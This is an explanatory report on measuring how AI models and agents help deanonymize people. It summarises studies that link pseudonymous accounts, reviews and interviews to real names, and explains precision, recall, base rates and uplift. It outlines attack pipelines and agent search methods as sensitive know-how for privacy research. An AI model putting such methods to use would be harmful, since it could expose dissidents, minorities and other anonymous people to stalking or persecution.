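# Measuring how much multimodal AI models help identify individuals and members of groups

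## What is measured when a model helps identify people

Multimodal AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accept text and pictures together and answer in ordinary language. People use them to summarise a report or read a menu in a photograph. The skills these tasks require, such as picking up small details, connecting them with general knowledge and searching the web, can also help someone find out who wrote an anonymous post, where a stranger took a picture, or whether a neighbour belongs to a particular religion. To measure how much the models help with this, researchers give them cases with known answers, called the "ground truth", and count how many the models get right.

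### Four tasks

Identifying people covers at least four different jobs, and a model can be good at one and poor at another.

Re-identification means linking an anonymous record, account or text to a particular real person. The usual example is finding the author of an anonymous blog. The answer is a name, so it can be marked right or wrong.

Image geolocation means using what a photograph shows to work out where someone took it, without the GPS coordinates that phones often store in the image file. *Nowhere to Hide*, a report from the campaign group Privacy International and several universities, reports that most people do not know widely available AI tools can locate their photos even without those coordinates. A guess can be partly right, and the correct street would help a stalker far more than the correct country, so researchers usually score the distance between the guess and the true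 location.

Matching a face can mean face verification or face identification. Face verification means deciding whether two images show the same person, as at an automatic passport gate. Face identification means searching a collection of faces for the person in an image. It gets harder as the collection grows, because every extra face is another chance of a false match.

Attribute inference means guessing a fact that a person did not state, such as their religion, ethnicity or home town. It does not have to involve finding the person's name. For example, a police force that already has a list of names may only want to know which people on it belong to a certain group.

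### How the answers combine

Nadia, a hypothetical person, lives in a city of 500,000 and posts under a pseudonym. She never mentions her religion, but a model infers from her posts about fasts and family weddings that she belongs to a minority that makes up 2% of the city. That leaves 10,000 people. She once posted the view from her kitchen window, and the model places it in a district where a tenth of the city lives, which leaves 1,000. Her complaints about night shifts suggest that she is a nurse, which fits perhaps one resident in a hundred, so 10 remain. Someone then compares a half-turned face in another of her pictures with ten staff portraits on a hospital website and picks one, which gives the account a name. The face comparison produced the name, but the earlier inferences had narrowed the candidates to ten.

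Privacy researchers measure this kind of narrowing in bits, where one bit halves the number of candidates. Picking one person out of 500,000 takes about 19 bits. Nadia's religion supplies 5.6 of them, the district 3.3, the occupation 6.6 and the face 3.3. Rare facts supply more bits than common ones, so members of small minorities start out easier to find than other people.

The arithmetic oversimplifies by treating the facts as independent. If most of the minority lives in that one district, the photograph adds very little. It also assumes that every step is correct. If each of the four steps is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are right only 41% of the time. In the other cases, the search will probably end with nobody or with the wrong nurse.

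### Identification before language models

None of this narrowing requires a language model. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used 1990 census counts to estimate that 87% of Americans (216 million of 248 million) had a combination of postcode, birth date and sex that nobody else shared. The estimate fell to 53% when town replaced postcode, and to 18% when county did. Golle, in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the postcode analysis on the 2000 census and got 63%.

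The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, shows why so few facts are enough to identify someone. Two sexes, five postcodes and a hundred years of birthdays give 365,000 possible combinations, but the city had only 54,805 voters. Sweeney bought the voter list, which included names and addresses, for twenty dollars. Hospital data of the period often left out patients' names but kept their postcode, birth date and sex, so anyone with both files could link a diagnosis to a name.

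Sweeney's method works when two tables share the same columns. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that a person's taste in films can identify them just as well as a birth date. In 2006 Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names, for the Netflix Prize, which offered $1 million for a better recommendation algorithm. The attack on this data starts from a few things that an adversary knows about somebody's viewing. It scores every record by how well its ratings and dates match that knowledge, giving extra weight to obscure films because few subscribers have rated them. It reports a match only if the best score exceeds the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores.

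Eight ratings and their dates were enough to single out 99% of the records, even if two of the ratings were completely wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. For 68% of the records, two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough.

In those runs the adversary's knowledge came from the Netflix records themselves. For a more realistic test, Narayanan and Shmatikov took a few dozen users of IMDb, a public film site, and found two whose public ratings pointed to a Netflix record. Those records were 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidates, while the margin for nearly all the other users was 2 or less. They inferred one person's political leanings from the matched viewing history, and thought the ratings of *Jesus of Nazareth* and *The Gospel of John* could support strong guesses about religion. They had no ground truth for the matches or the inferences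 and offered the test as a proof of concept. It still fairly illustrates the danger, because the person had kept those ratings off IMDb.

### Practical obscurity

Identification was already this easy in 2000 and 2008 when the data was in neat columns, as both attacks require. Most anonymous accounts still stayed anonymous, mainly because identifying people from forum posts took too much work. A skilled investigator had to read the posts, and few targets were worth the time.

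This protection is called practical obscurity, a term that appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 decision *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee*. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group had asked the FBI for the parts of a man's criminal record that were matters of public record. They argued that he had almost no privacy left to lose because the events had already been public. The justices let the FBI withhold the record. They saw "a vast difference" between papers that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country and a single computerised summary of them. The summary would remove the work of collecting the information, even though it would contain no new facts.

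Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, apply the term "practical obscurity" to the internet, where it means the assumption that unmasking people is possible in theory but too expensive to do broadly. They argue that this assumption no longer holds, since large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can now match accounts to people at scale.

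### Precision, recall and base rate

The danger of such a tool depends partly on how often it is right, and measuring that takes more than one percentage. Suppose a ministry has a list of its staff and 1,000 anonymous accounts that criticise it, 100 of which belong to staff. A tool names the right owner for 60 of those 100 and gives no answer for the other 40. It should give no answer for the remaining 900 accounts, but it names a member of staff for 5% of them, which makes 45 false accusations.

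Recall is the share of findable targets that the tool correctly finds, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Precision is the share of the answers given that are correct, here 60 out of 105, or 57%. The base rate is how common the thing sought is in the population searched, here 10%. If only the base rate changes, precision moves a great deal:

| Accounts that belong to staff | Correct names | False names | Recall | Precision |
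| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 of 1,000 | 300 | 25 | 60% | 92% |
| 100 of 1,000 | 60 | 45 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 of 1,000 | 6 | about 50 | 60% | 11% |

The tool is the same in every row. Precision equals *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is recall, *b* is the base rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate (the 5% above). When *b* is small, false alarms far outnumber correct matches.

A precision figure means little without the base rate of the test that produced it. In most of Lermen and colleagues' experiments, every target has a true match among the candidates, which they describe as a best case for the attacker. They vary that assumption in a separate analysis. They note that when a match is very unlikely to exist, almost any guess will be false.

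A tool can also trade recall for precision by abstaining, or giving no answer, unless the evidence is strong. The Netflix Prize attack does this with a threshold of 1.5 standard deviations. Users will want a high threshold if they must not accuse the wrong person and a low one if they want a long list of suspects.

### Capability, propensity and uplift

Everything so far concerns capability, meaning what a model can do. Propensity is what it does when somebody asks. The two can differ greatly because companies train their models to decline some requests, so a model that can name the owner of an account may refuse to.

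Results often combine refusals with abstentions. In one of their tests, Lermen and colleagues gave an agent (here a model that runs its own web searches) material from interviews with 33 scientists. It returned no name for 22 of them, which the paper counts together as "refusals or abstentions". If the model refused because of a policy, another model or another wording might still produce the name. If it abstained because the interview revealed too little, the scientist was safer, at least for the time being.

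Uplift is how much using the model improves an adversary's success, speed or cost over the best alternative. The baseline is what people or older tools achieve without the model. Suppose a model correctly identifies where 70% of photographs were taken. A jealous former husband who could have located hardly any of them gains a lot of accuracy. An intelligence service whose analysts also locate 70% gains no accuracy, but it may gain speed if its analysts need an afternoon for each picture and the model needs a minute.

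Lermen and colleagues think the change lies in this second kind of gain. A skilled investigator would also recognise the clues their models exploit, but the models make it possible to look for them with little effort. Comparing accuracy alone would miss this gain, which is one reason why measuring uplift properly takes a trial in which some human participants have the model and others do not.

### Persecution, and the harm of a wrong answer

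One of the worst uses of such a tool would be to hunt for members of a group to persecute them. Article 7 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, defines persecution more narrowly than everyday usage does. It defines it as the "intentional and severe deprivation of fundamental rights", contrary to international law, because of a group's identity (International Criminal Court, 2021). The protected grounds are political, racial, national, ethnic, cultural, religious and gender, plus any others that international law universally recognises as impermissible.

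To count as persecution, the deprivation must also accompany another grave act, such as murder, torture or unlawful imprisonment, and form part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. An employer who looks up an applicant's religion and rejects them for it is discriminating, but is not committing persecution in this sense. Whether sexual orientation and gender identity are protected is contested. Hathaway and Kiernan (2026) argue in *Queering the Crime of Persecution* that they should be.

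In one of their cases, a 22-year-old activist ran into a new Russian checkpoint in occupied Kherson, Ukraine, in May 2022. Soldiers searched his phone and found that he belonged to several LGBTQI+ channels on the messaging app Telegram and ran one of them. They beat him, and he spent 64 days in detention, where he was beaten again, given electric shocks and questioned about other LGBTQI+ people. The soldiers used no AI and needed his phone to find this out, but someone who could infer the same thing from public posts would not need the phone.

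The soldiers had evidence, but persecutors often act on much less, so Hathaway and Kiernan write of "real or perceived" identity. In another of their cases, in Afghanistan after the Taliban took Kabul, a man had cleared the checkpoints when an armed man called him a slur for gay people and transgender women. Taliban members then took him away and abused him for hours.

Courts have disagreed about whether attacking someone wrongly taken for a member of a group counts as persecution. Judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held in 2013 that such a victim still suffers discrimination in fact, as the crime of persecution requires. The supreme chamber of the Cambodian court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders held that an attack on a non-member is not persecution, although its consequences "are real for the victim". At the International Criminal Court in 2014, judges deciding whether to confirm charges looked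 to what the attackers believed. They found substantial grounds to believe that attackers had targeted at least 348 people as "perceived supporters" of the Ivorian politician Alassane Ouattara. All three rulings appear in the Case Matrix Network's collection of rulings on international crimes.

Whatever the legal label, a person whom the police wrongly take for a member of a group can be imprisoned just as a real member can, so a tool with low precision can still do harm. In the last row of the table above, the tool is right about 11% of the time. A stalker looking for one particular woman would find that close to useless, but a ministry prepared to arrest everyone the tool names would catch six of its ten critics, along with up to 50 people who had written nothing.

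## Matching anonymous writing to its author

The ministry in the example above had a list of its staff and wanted to know which anonymous accounts were theirs. In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues published a test of nearly the same task. They took LinkedIn profiles, which give people's real names and careers, and looked for each person's account on Hacker News, a technology forum where many people post under pseudonyms.

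### The four stages of the attack

The attacker starts with one profile, called the query, and a pool of candidate accounts. They then either pick a candidate or abstain. The attack has four stages: extract, search, reason and calibrate.

In the extract stage, a language model turns an account's posts into a short profile of the writer. It picks out details such as a home town, profession, hobby or firmly held opinion, and drops comments that reveal nothing. One invented profile in the paper describes a paediatric nurse in a small Canadian town who keeps pythons, brews mead and plays the mandolin. The Netflix Prize attack could not have used her posts, because it needed a table of ratings and dates.

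The search stage narrows the profiles to a shortlist. Another model turns each profile into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Comparing these lists takes little computation, so the attack can check the query against every candidate and keep the closest. It kept 100 in the LinkedIn test and 15 in one of the tests on Reddit, a site of separate discussion forums.

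In the reason stage, a language model compares the query's profile with the shortlisted ones and returns one proposed match, or none. In the LinkedIn test, a cheap model made this choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which is more expensive, then checked only the chosen pair for each query.

The calibrate stage assigns a confidence level to each proposed match, and the attacker discards every match below some threshold. In the LinkedIn test, the checking model gave each match a score. In one Reddit test, the researchers instead ran a tournament in which a model judged which of two proposed matches was more plausible. They ranked the matches by their results after 15 rounds. A tournament needs a large batch of matches to compare, so it would suit a government trying to identify a whole platform's users but would not help a stalker with one target.

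### Where the known answers come from

Nobody can tell whether an attack on a truly anonymous account has named the right person without knowing who owns the account, and finding out would expose the owner. Lermen and colleagues avoided this problem in two ways.

One method used accounts that were never anonymous and removed the link between them. It started with 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had posted the profile's address on their Hacker News page. A language model then deleted names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News side, and the attack had to match the accounts again. The rule was to delete any detail that would lead straight to the account's owner if someone searched for it online. The name of a person's own software project was therefore removed, but their university, a colleague's name or a café they liked could stay, because searching for those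 would not lead straight to the owner.

People who show their real name on an account have little reason to be careful about what they write there. Someone trying to stay anonymous would probably mention their employer less often, so this test is likely to overestimate recall.

The other way was to split each Reddit user's history in two and treat the halves as if they came from different people. This gives thousands of pairs known to match, and it can include people who never revealed their name. The researchers split some histories by forum and others by date, leaving out a year of comments in the middle so that the two halves would not cover the same news.

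Both halves of each history come from the same account, which probably raises recall, because people who open a second account to discuss their health or politics may write about quite different things on it. The test also leaves out occasional posters, which probably raises recall too. A history had to span at least three years and contain at least 100 comments on each side of the gap.

### How many accounts the attack found

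The pool for the LinkedIn test held about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. The Reddit test that split histories by date had 5,000 queries and 10,000 candidates. This table gives the recall at two levels of precision:

| Method | LinkedIn, 90% precision | LinkedIn, 99% precision | Reddit by date, 90% precision | Reddit by date, 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
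| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With the tournament added | not used | not used | 67.3% | 38.4% |

At 99% precision and 45.1% recall, the attack found the right account for about 445 of the 987 people and the wrong one for four or five.

Embeddings alone do reasonably well if the attacker can accept one wrong answer in ten, but very badly if only one in a hundred may be wrong. They often get the right account onto the shortlist, and in the Reddit test it was among the top 15 about 80% of the time. But they are poor at distinguishing the correct match from similar accounts, and reasoning gives a tenfold gain at this step in the LinkedIn test.

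The classical attack adapts the Netflix Prize method to compare 332 attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. It ranked the right account first for 5.1% of the queries but could rarely distinguish these correct matches from the wrong ones. The type of data explains much of this failure. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reused the Netflix Prize data, which suits the old methods. With very little information about each person, a classical matcher identified 56.0% of them and AI agents identified 79.2%. So language models help most where the evidence is ordinary prose, as most online evidence about people is.

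Recall falls as the pool grows, though slowly. At 90% precision, the LinkedIn attack with reasoning found 68.3% of its targets among 1,000 candidates and 55.2% among 89,000. With embeddings alone, recall fell from 47.6% to 26.6%. (The analysis of pool size also gives a recall of 33.0% at 99% precision with the full pool, lower than the 45.1% in the main results. Either figure is far above what embeddings manage alone.)

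The attack did much worse when it had only opinions about films to go on. For this test Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 people who posted both in Reddit's largest film forum and in at least one of five smaller ones, and reduced everything they had written to film titles, ratings and dates. Recall at 99% precision was just 2.8%. Nearly half of these people had mentioned only one film in both places, which gives any method very little to work with. Recall rose steeply with the number of films in common:

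| Films mentioned in both places | People | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% | 1.2% |
| 2–4 | 3,693 | 8.4% | 2.5% |
| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% | 7.1% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% | 17.0% |

No single post in this test was enough to identify its author. Someone who has posted anonymously for a year without being identifiable may become identifiable in the second year just because there is more writing to compare.

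### When most people have no match

In all the results so far, every query had a match in the pool. In a real ministry, though, most employees do not run an anonymous account, and those who do may not use the platform being searched.

Lermen and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of mistake. The wrong-match rate, *w*, is how often the attack picks the wrong candidate for someone who does have a match. The false-alarm rate, *f*, is how often it picks anybody at all for someone who has none. If *t* is the true-match rate, or recall, and π is the share of queries that have a match, then

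precision = π*t* / (π*t* + π*w* + (1 − π)*f*).

This is the formula from the first section with a term added for wrong matches. Suppose *t* is 0.45, *w* is 0.03 and *f* is 0.01. If every query has a match, precision is 0.45 / 0.48, or about 94%.

If only one query in a hundred has a match, precision drops to about 31%. In 10,000 queries, the attack would name the right account for 45 of the 100 people with a match and the wrong account for 3. It would also name an account for 99 of the 9,900 people without a match, so only 45 of its 147 answers would be correct.

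An attacker can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimated the effect using the Reddit histories split by date and another 5,000 queries that had no match. They report that the attack would still have a recall of at least 9% at 90% precision if only one query in 10,000 had a match.

The recall figure is sound enough, but 5,000 queries are too few to establish the precision. With matches that rare, 90% precision allows at most about one false alarm in a million queries, so the test must have produced none at that threshold. If the true false-alarm rate were one in 10,000, 5,000 queries would still produce no false alarms more often than not, but precision would be about 8%. On this evidence, an attack on a whole population, where matches are very rare, could be accurate or nearly useless.

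### An agent that searches the web

The four-stage attack needs a pool of candidates collected in advance. Lermen and colleagues also tested an agent that had no such pool and searched the open web for a name. They summarised the posts of 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers and asked the agent to identify each person.

It named 226 of them correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The researchers compare this with the hours a human investigator might need, though they did not run a trial with investigators. They also warn that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts.

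Two smaller tests on Reddit show how much the agent's success depends on what people write about. It named 13 of 25 users of academic forums correctly and 5 wrongly. Of 36 people who had asked for advice on their CVs in a forum for software engineers, it named 9 correctly and 1 wrongly. After direct identifiers were removed, many of these engineers' remaining text was only about software engineering in general, which fits a great many people.

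The interviews with 33 scientists mentioned in the first section are a more realistic test because they were already anonymized when the researchers got them. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, had removed some identifying details from 125 interviews with scientists about their use of AI before publishing them. The agent proposed names for 11 of the 33. Lermen and colleagues judged 9 to be right and rejected 2 because details in the interview contradicted the proposed person's academic profile. They didn't have the scientists' true identities, so they could only check the 9 matches using their own judgment.

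They had also picked these 33 scientists for having talked about their past research, which often leads to a published paper with a name on it. The 9 scientists identified make up 27% of the 33 and 7% of the full dataset. The second figure is a lower bound because the agent never tried the other 92.

### Recognising how someone writes

Lermen and colleagues mostly rely on what people write about. Authorship attribution, an older field, relies on how they write, including their sentence lengths, punctuation and how often they use small words such as "which". A careful person can avoid mentioning her employer, but will find it much harder to change habits she has never noticed.

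Style alone has tended to fail to identify authors when there are many candidates. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, modelled how well different methods work as the number of candidates grows. They forecast that one deep-learning method, which its developers had tested on 500 authors, would quickly become less effective beyond 100 to 1,000 people. They thought it might work for only a few people with unusual styles or topics among all of a country's internet users.

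Zhang and Zhang (2026) found in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* that a language model can do better if it compares texts a few at a time. They collected 147,367 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews without the reviewers' names. Given one review, their method looks for others by the same person. It first uses embeddings to narrow the pool to 2,000 reviews. It then sorts these at random into groups of ten, and a language model picks the two in each group that read most like the given review. The selected reviews go into new groups, and the process repeats until no more than 20 are left. The whole procedure runs five times with different groups, so that one bad grouping does not eliminate the right review.

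Since the reviewers' names are secret, Zhang and Zhang asked nine reviewers to submit a total of 25 of their own reviews and say which of the results were also theirs. In 7 of the 25 cases (28%), the top five results included another review by the same person. In 11 cases (44%), the top 20 results did, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

That is much better than chance, but the sample is tiny. Eleven hits out of 25 are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 27% and 63%, and the 25 cases are not independent, because they come from only nine people. A hit also means less here than in the LinkedIn test. The method always returns a list of 20 reviews, so the attacker still has to work out which one, if any, is right. That review is also anonymous, so the attacker needs a signed text to compare it with to get a name.

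Success rates were higher for more personal writing. With posts by 1,500 bloggers, the top 20 results included another post by the same author 94% of the time, and with the emails of 174 people at the energy company Enron, the figure was 88%. The model was instructed to look at style, but it could also have used topic, which would make a blogger who writes about horses every week easy to recognise.

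*Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) criticizes most earlier work on scientific writing because topic and leftover metadata can account for most correct matches when the candidates come from many fields. When the candidates were all experts in closely related areas, the language models still picked up signs of authorship that human reviewers could not reliably detect. *The Chatbot Knows It's You* (2026) addresses the same problem by linking anonymous chatbot sessions on different topics. Its method scored 92% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. It scored 89% using only the chatbot's replies, because chatbots tend to mirror the user's style. Topic therefore does not explain all of the methods' success, although neither result shows how well they would work on a pool of 89,000 candidates.

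Questions to a chatbot are hard to match to their authors because they are short and not written for an audience. Some companies now pass customers' questions on to AI developers without the customers' names or internet addresses. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a developer could still recognise customers from what they type. It used real conversations from SWE-Chat, which contains programmers' sessions with coding assistants, and WildChat, which contains general conversations with OpenAI's models. The median conversation in each collection has about 50 words from the user. The attack compared the latest quarter of the conversations with earlier ones whose authors were known. Some of the people in the latest quarter had no earlier conversations to match.

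The researchers set the threshold so that the attack wrongly recognised 10% of the newcomers. At that setting, it correctly linked at least one conversation for 50–75% of the known SWE-Chat users and for up to 10% of the known WildChat users. The SWE-Chat figure comes from only about 30 people, and the WildChat figure from 500 to 1,500 users. The WildChat data has no real names and treats each combination of internet address and browser settings as a user.

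If half of the people were newcomers, the attack's precision (the share of its matches that are correct) would be at most 50% on WildChat, because it would wrongly recognise as many newcomers as it correctly linked known users. On SWE-Chat, precision would be at most 83–88%. The WildChat result might be good enough for a developer that wanted to target advertising, but a police force asking the developer for one person's questions would often get somebody else's.

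On SWE-Chat, Pham and colleagues found that embeddings worked better than counts of short letter sequences, a traditional measure of style. On WildChat, the counts sometimes did as well or slightly better. Having a language model re-order the matches did not help in early experiments, whereas reasoning greatly improved the LinkedIn results. This is probably because 50 words of instructions contain far fewer facts to reason about than years of forum posts.

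Rewriting the questions to remove personal details and quirks of style hardly protected anyone. A person counts as identified if the attack links any one of their conversations to them, so a defence has to work for every conversation.

The newest method doesn't need a list of candidate authors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) gave models a single text, with no web access or writing samples, and asked who wrote it. One of the researchers had been a program chair of ICML, another machine-learning conference, and had access to 15,136 unpublished reviews from 2020. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of them, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, did so for 5%.

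Fable 5.2 gave the right username for recent Reddit comments 31% of the time. It was right 79% of the time in a forum about the programming language C++ and 13% of the time in one about anthropology. A username doesn't by itself identify a person, but in the LinkedIn test, the link between username and person was the easy part to check.

Its confidence also helped to show which answers were right. On the recent public texts, it gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. An attacker could therefore ignore the rest, much as in the calibrate stage. But the method depends on the model having seen plenty of the author's other writing, so a dissident who has never published under her own name is much safer from this attack than a professor. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, could not name the writer of any of 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it.

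### How far the results carry over

The most common complaint about the LinkedIn test is that its targets were easy to identify. A reader of the online summary by Lermen and colleagues pointed out that the people in both kinds of test were not trying to stay anonymous. Another reader replied that the redacted interviews came closest to a proper test.

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may be too high, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to the real world, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often about an ordinary profile. They conclude that when the attack gives an answer, it is likely to be right in any setting.

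The first claim is plausible, but the conclusion does not follow. In the earlier example, *t* was 0.45 and *w* was 0.03. If people who hide carefully bring *t* down to 0.05, precision falls from 94% to about 63%, even if everyone has a match and *w* stays the same. Careful people would be harder to find, and the attacker would have less reason to trust any matches.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) partly answer the complaint in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. Their system inferred facts about Reddit users, and they counted how many LinkedIn profiles fitted those facts. When they repeated the search with facts that weaker methods had extracted from the same users, many more profiles fitted. The better tool therefore made a difference, and the users were not so exposed that any tool would have found them. The comparison does not show whether the users were typical.

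A second worry is that Hacker News and Reddit are probably in the training data of most language models, so a model might identify an account from memory instead of inferring whose it is. Lermen and colleagues think memory cannot fully explain the results, because the attack improved when the model spent longer reasoning. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 99% precision rose from 36.0% with low reasoning effort to 45.1% with high effort. They add that LinkedIn profiles are probably not in the training data.

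Improvement with reasoning effort now looks like weak evidence that a model isn't relying on memory, because Desai and colleagues found that longer reasoning also helps a model recall people with whom it is barely familiar. More effort raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 8% to 38% on Reddit users it rated as only a little familiar, although it had no profiles to compare and no web access.

Lermen and colleagues also reply that memory would not reduce the danger, since a model that remembers a platform can be used against the people on it. That is right for Reddit, but memory does matter for predicting what would happen on a private forum or a platform that has kept its posts out of training data, which their experiments cannot settle.

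The projections to very large pools are the least certain results. Lermen and colleagues found that recall in the LinkedIn test fell by about 9 percentage points each time the pool grew tenfold. They extended this trend in a straight line, which gave a projected recall, at 90% precision, of about 45% among a million candidates and 27% among 100 million. They describe a similar projection for Reddit as coarse and ask readers to allow for large errors.

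Rocher and colleagues tested several ways of forecasting identification rates and found that common curves can greatly overestimate or underestimate them. One of these is a straight line, which assumes that the rate falls by the same number of percentage points each time the pool grows tenfold. In one of their examples, a method identifies 99% of people in a pool of 100 and 80% in a pool of 1,000. A line through those two points predicts 61% for a pool of 10,000, but the method identifies only 21%.

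Their own model did better, but it was also inaccurate when predicting results for much larger pools. For methods that work from imprecise evidence such as faces, movements or writing, its typical error was 10 percentage points when the pool grew tenfold. When the pool grew a thousandfold, the error was 23 points, compared with 29 for choosing a number at random. These errors are for how often a method is right when it always answers, so they do not transfer exactly to recall at a fixed precision. Still, a recall somewhere near 45% is a reasonable guess for a million candidates, because that pool is only about eleven times larger than the 89,000 tested. The 27% estimate for 100 million candidates has little support beyond the extrapolated line, because that pool is more than a thousand times larger.

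## What web search and memorised knowledge add

*Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) linked six of the scientists in Anthropic's published interviews to specific publications, a month before Lermen and colleagues put names to scientists in the same interviews. A model first picked out the 24 of 125 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent then searched the web for each paper or thesis and rated its confidence in what it found. It gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li checked these by hand and accepted six. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50. Some of the six had described a thesis, which has only one author, whereas finding a paper with several authors only narrows down who the scientist could be.

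Ko and colleagues used a different agent and also identified six of the scientists. They could not tell whether these were the same six, because neither project published the names. Anthropic told Li that the participants had agreed to the release of their transcripts, and called its removal of details "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

These results do not show how the agents got their answers. An agent might find an unknown student's thesis through a web search, or the model might have memorised the thesis during training and the agent might search only to check. The difference affects how people can be protected. A student can ask a university to take down a web page, but this does not affect a model that has already memorised its contents. A model is unlikely to have memorised details about someone who appears on a single obscure page, but a search can still find that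 page.

### How to tell whether a model already knew

Repeating the questions without the search tool is the obvious way to check how much a model can answer from memory. In *Think Big, Search Small* (2026), a study of search agents, a DeepSeek model with no documents to consult gave exactly the right answer to about 37% of 3,869 test questions, and Qwen3-32B did so for about 19%. The researchers therefore used Qwen3-32B to write the answers in their experiments, so that a correct answer would mostly reflect what the search had found.

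An evaluator can also compare agents on the same question when only some of them found the key evidence. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), this happened on 366 questions. The agents that found the evidence answered correctly 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%, so these agents could hardly ever answer from memory alone. Memory may still have helped them search, because an agent that knows something about a subject can write better queries.

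As with the ICML reviews, a model can recognise an author from a text it has never seen. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished film review of her own and told it not to search. It named her, although she had never published a film review. It also named her as the author of a college application essay from 15 years earlier, but it could not identify friends of hers who publish little under their own names. Piper describes these tests in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument.

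One of Piper's readers suggested that the model might tend to guess her name because she is known for playing this guessing game with chatbots. There is some support for this, since the model's wrong guesses included Piper when she tried a friend's private messages. A proper test therefore needs texts by many other people, to show how often the model gives the same name when it is wrong.

Desai and colleagues estimated in advance whom a model might recognise by giving it only a name and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Claude Fable 5.2 later identified who wrote 76% of the unpublished ICML reviews by people it had rated 3, and none of those by people it had rated 0. On Reddit, Claude Opus 5.5's ratings were a better predictor of which users it would identify than the users' posting activity was (89% against 78%, on a scale where 50% is guessing).

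Some of this memory is about which researchers work on which topics. For each of 34 new research papers, Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to name two researchers who work on the paper's topic. It named one of the paper's authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When given the full text and asked who wrote it, it was right for 76%.

### A test with known answers

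These checks don't help much when nobody knows the right answer, as with Anthropic's interviews. In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews, including those with people outside science. On the first pass it gave a confident answer for 124, but for 60 of these it had only found Anthropic's dataset online. Over repeated runs, it consistently named the same person each time for 43 interviews (3.4%), although an agent can be consistently wrong.

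They therefore built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 synthetic interviews based on real people. These people had introduced themselves on r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users say who they are and take questions from strangers. Each had linked to at least one web page that still worked. A language model listed facts from these pages, and GPT-5.4 mini then wrote an imaginary interview in which the person talks about using AI at work. Every interview uses the same eight questions, which are modelled on Anthropic's.

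Two other models flagged details that identified the person too directly, and human reviewers checked the flagged interviews. For example, they deleted a company's name if the speaker had founded it, but could keep it if the speaker only worked there. They also removed all people's names.

To check that the synthetic interviews were realistic, Wen and Li asked 30 people to judge whether interviews were real or synthetic, using 50 of each. The readers were right 49.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They judged 70% of the synthetic interviews and 69% of the real ones to be real.

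The interviews read naturally, but they probably reveal more about the person than real ones do. GPT-5.4 mini had instructions to include as many of the person's facts as it could without spoiling the conversation, and it included about half. Someone talking to Anthropic about their job isn't trying to fit in as many facts about themselves as possible.

### What the agents found

Wen and Li tested 11 model configurations with search and ran four of the models again without it. They explicitly told each agent to identify the interviewee and allowed it up to ten searches through a service called Tavily. They hid results from r/IAmA, where the agent could have found the interviewee's own introduction.

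The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0–48.3% of the interviews. Two used open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. The other three used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two of Google's Gemini models. The five differed far more in speed than in accuracy, averaging between 41 and 258 seconds per interview.

The scoring was generous. An answer counted as correct if any name in it was right, and some agents gave several. DeepSeek-V4 Flash, for example, produced 2,087 names for the 822 interviews. The scoring also allowed so much misspelling that "David Mitchell" would count as a match for "David Miller", although few wrong guesses are likely to be that close to the right name.

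An attacker can filter out most of the wrong names in the agents' long lists by using the agents' own confidence ratings. For the six strongest configurations, only 18–45% of all the names were right, but 89–97% of those rated "high" or "very high" were. The same rating can be more reliable from one model than from another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's names were right 97% of the time when it rated them "very high" but only 44% of the time when it rated them "high". An attacker would need some cases with known answers to find out how reliable each model's ratings are.

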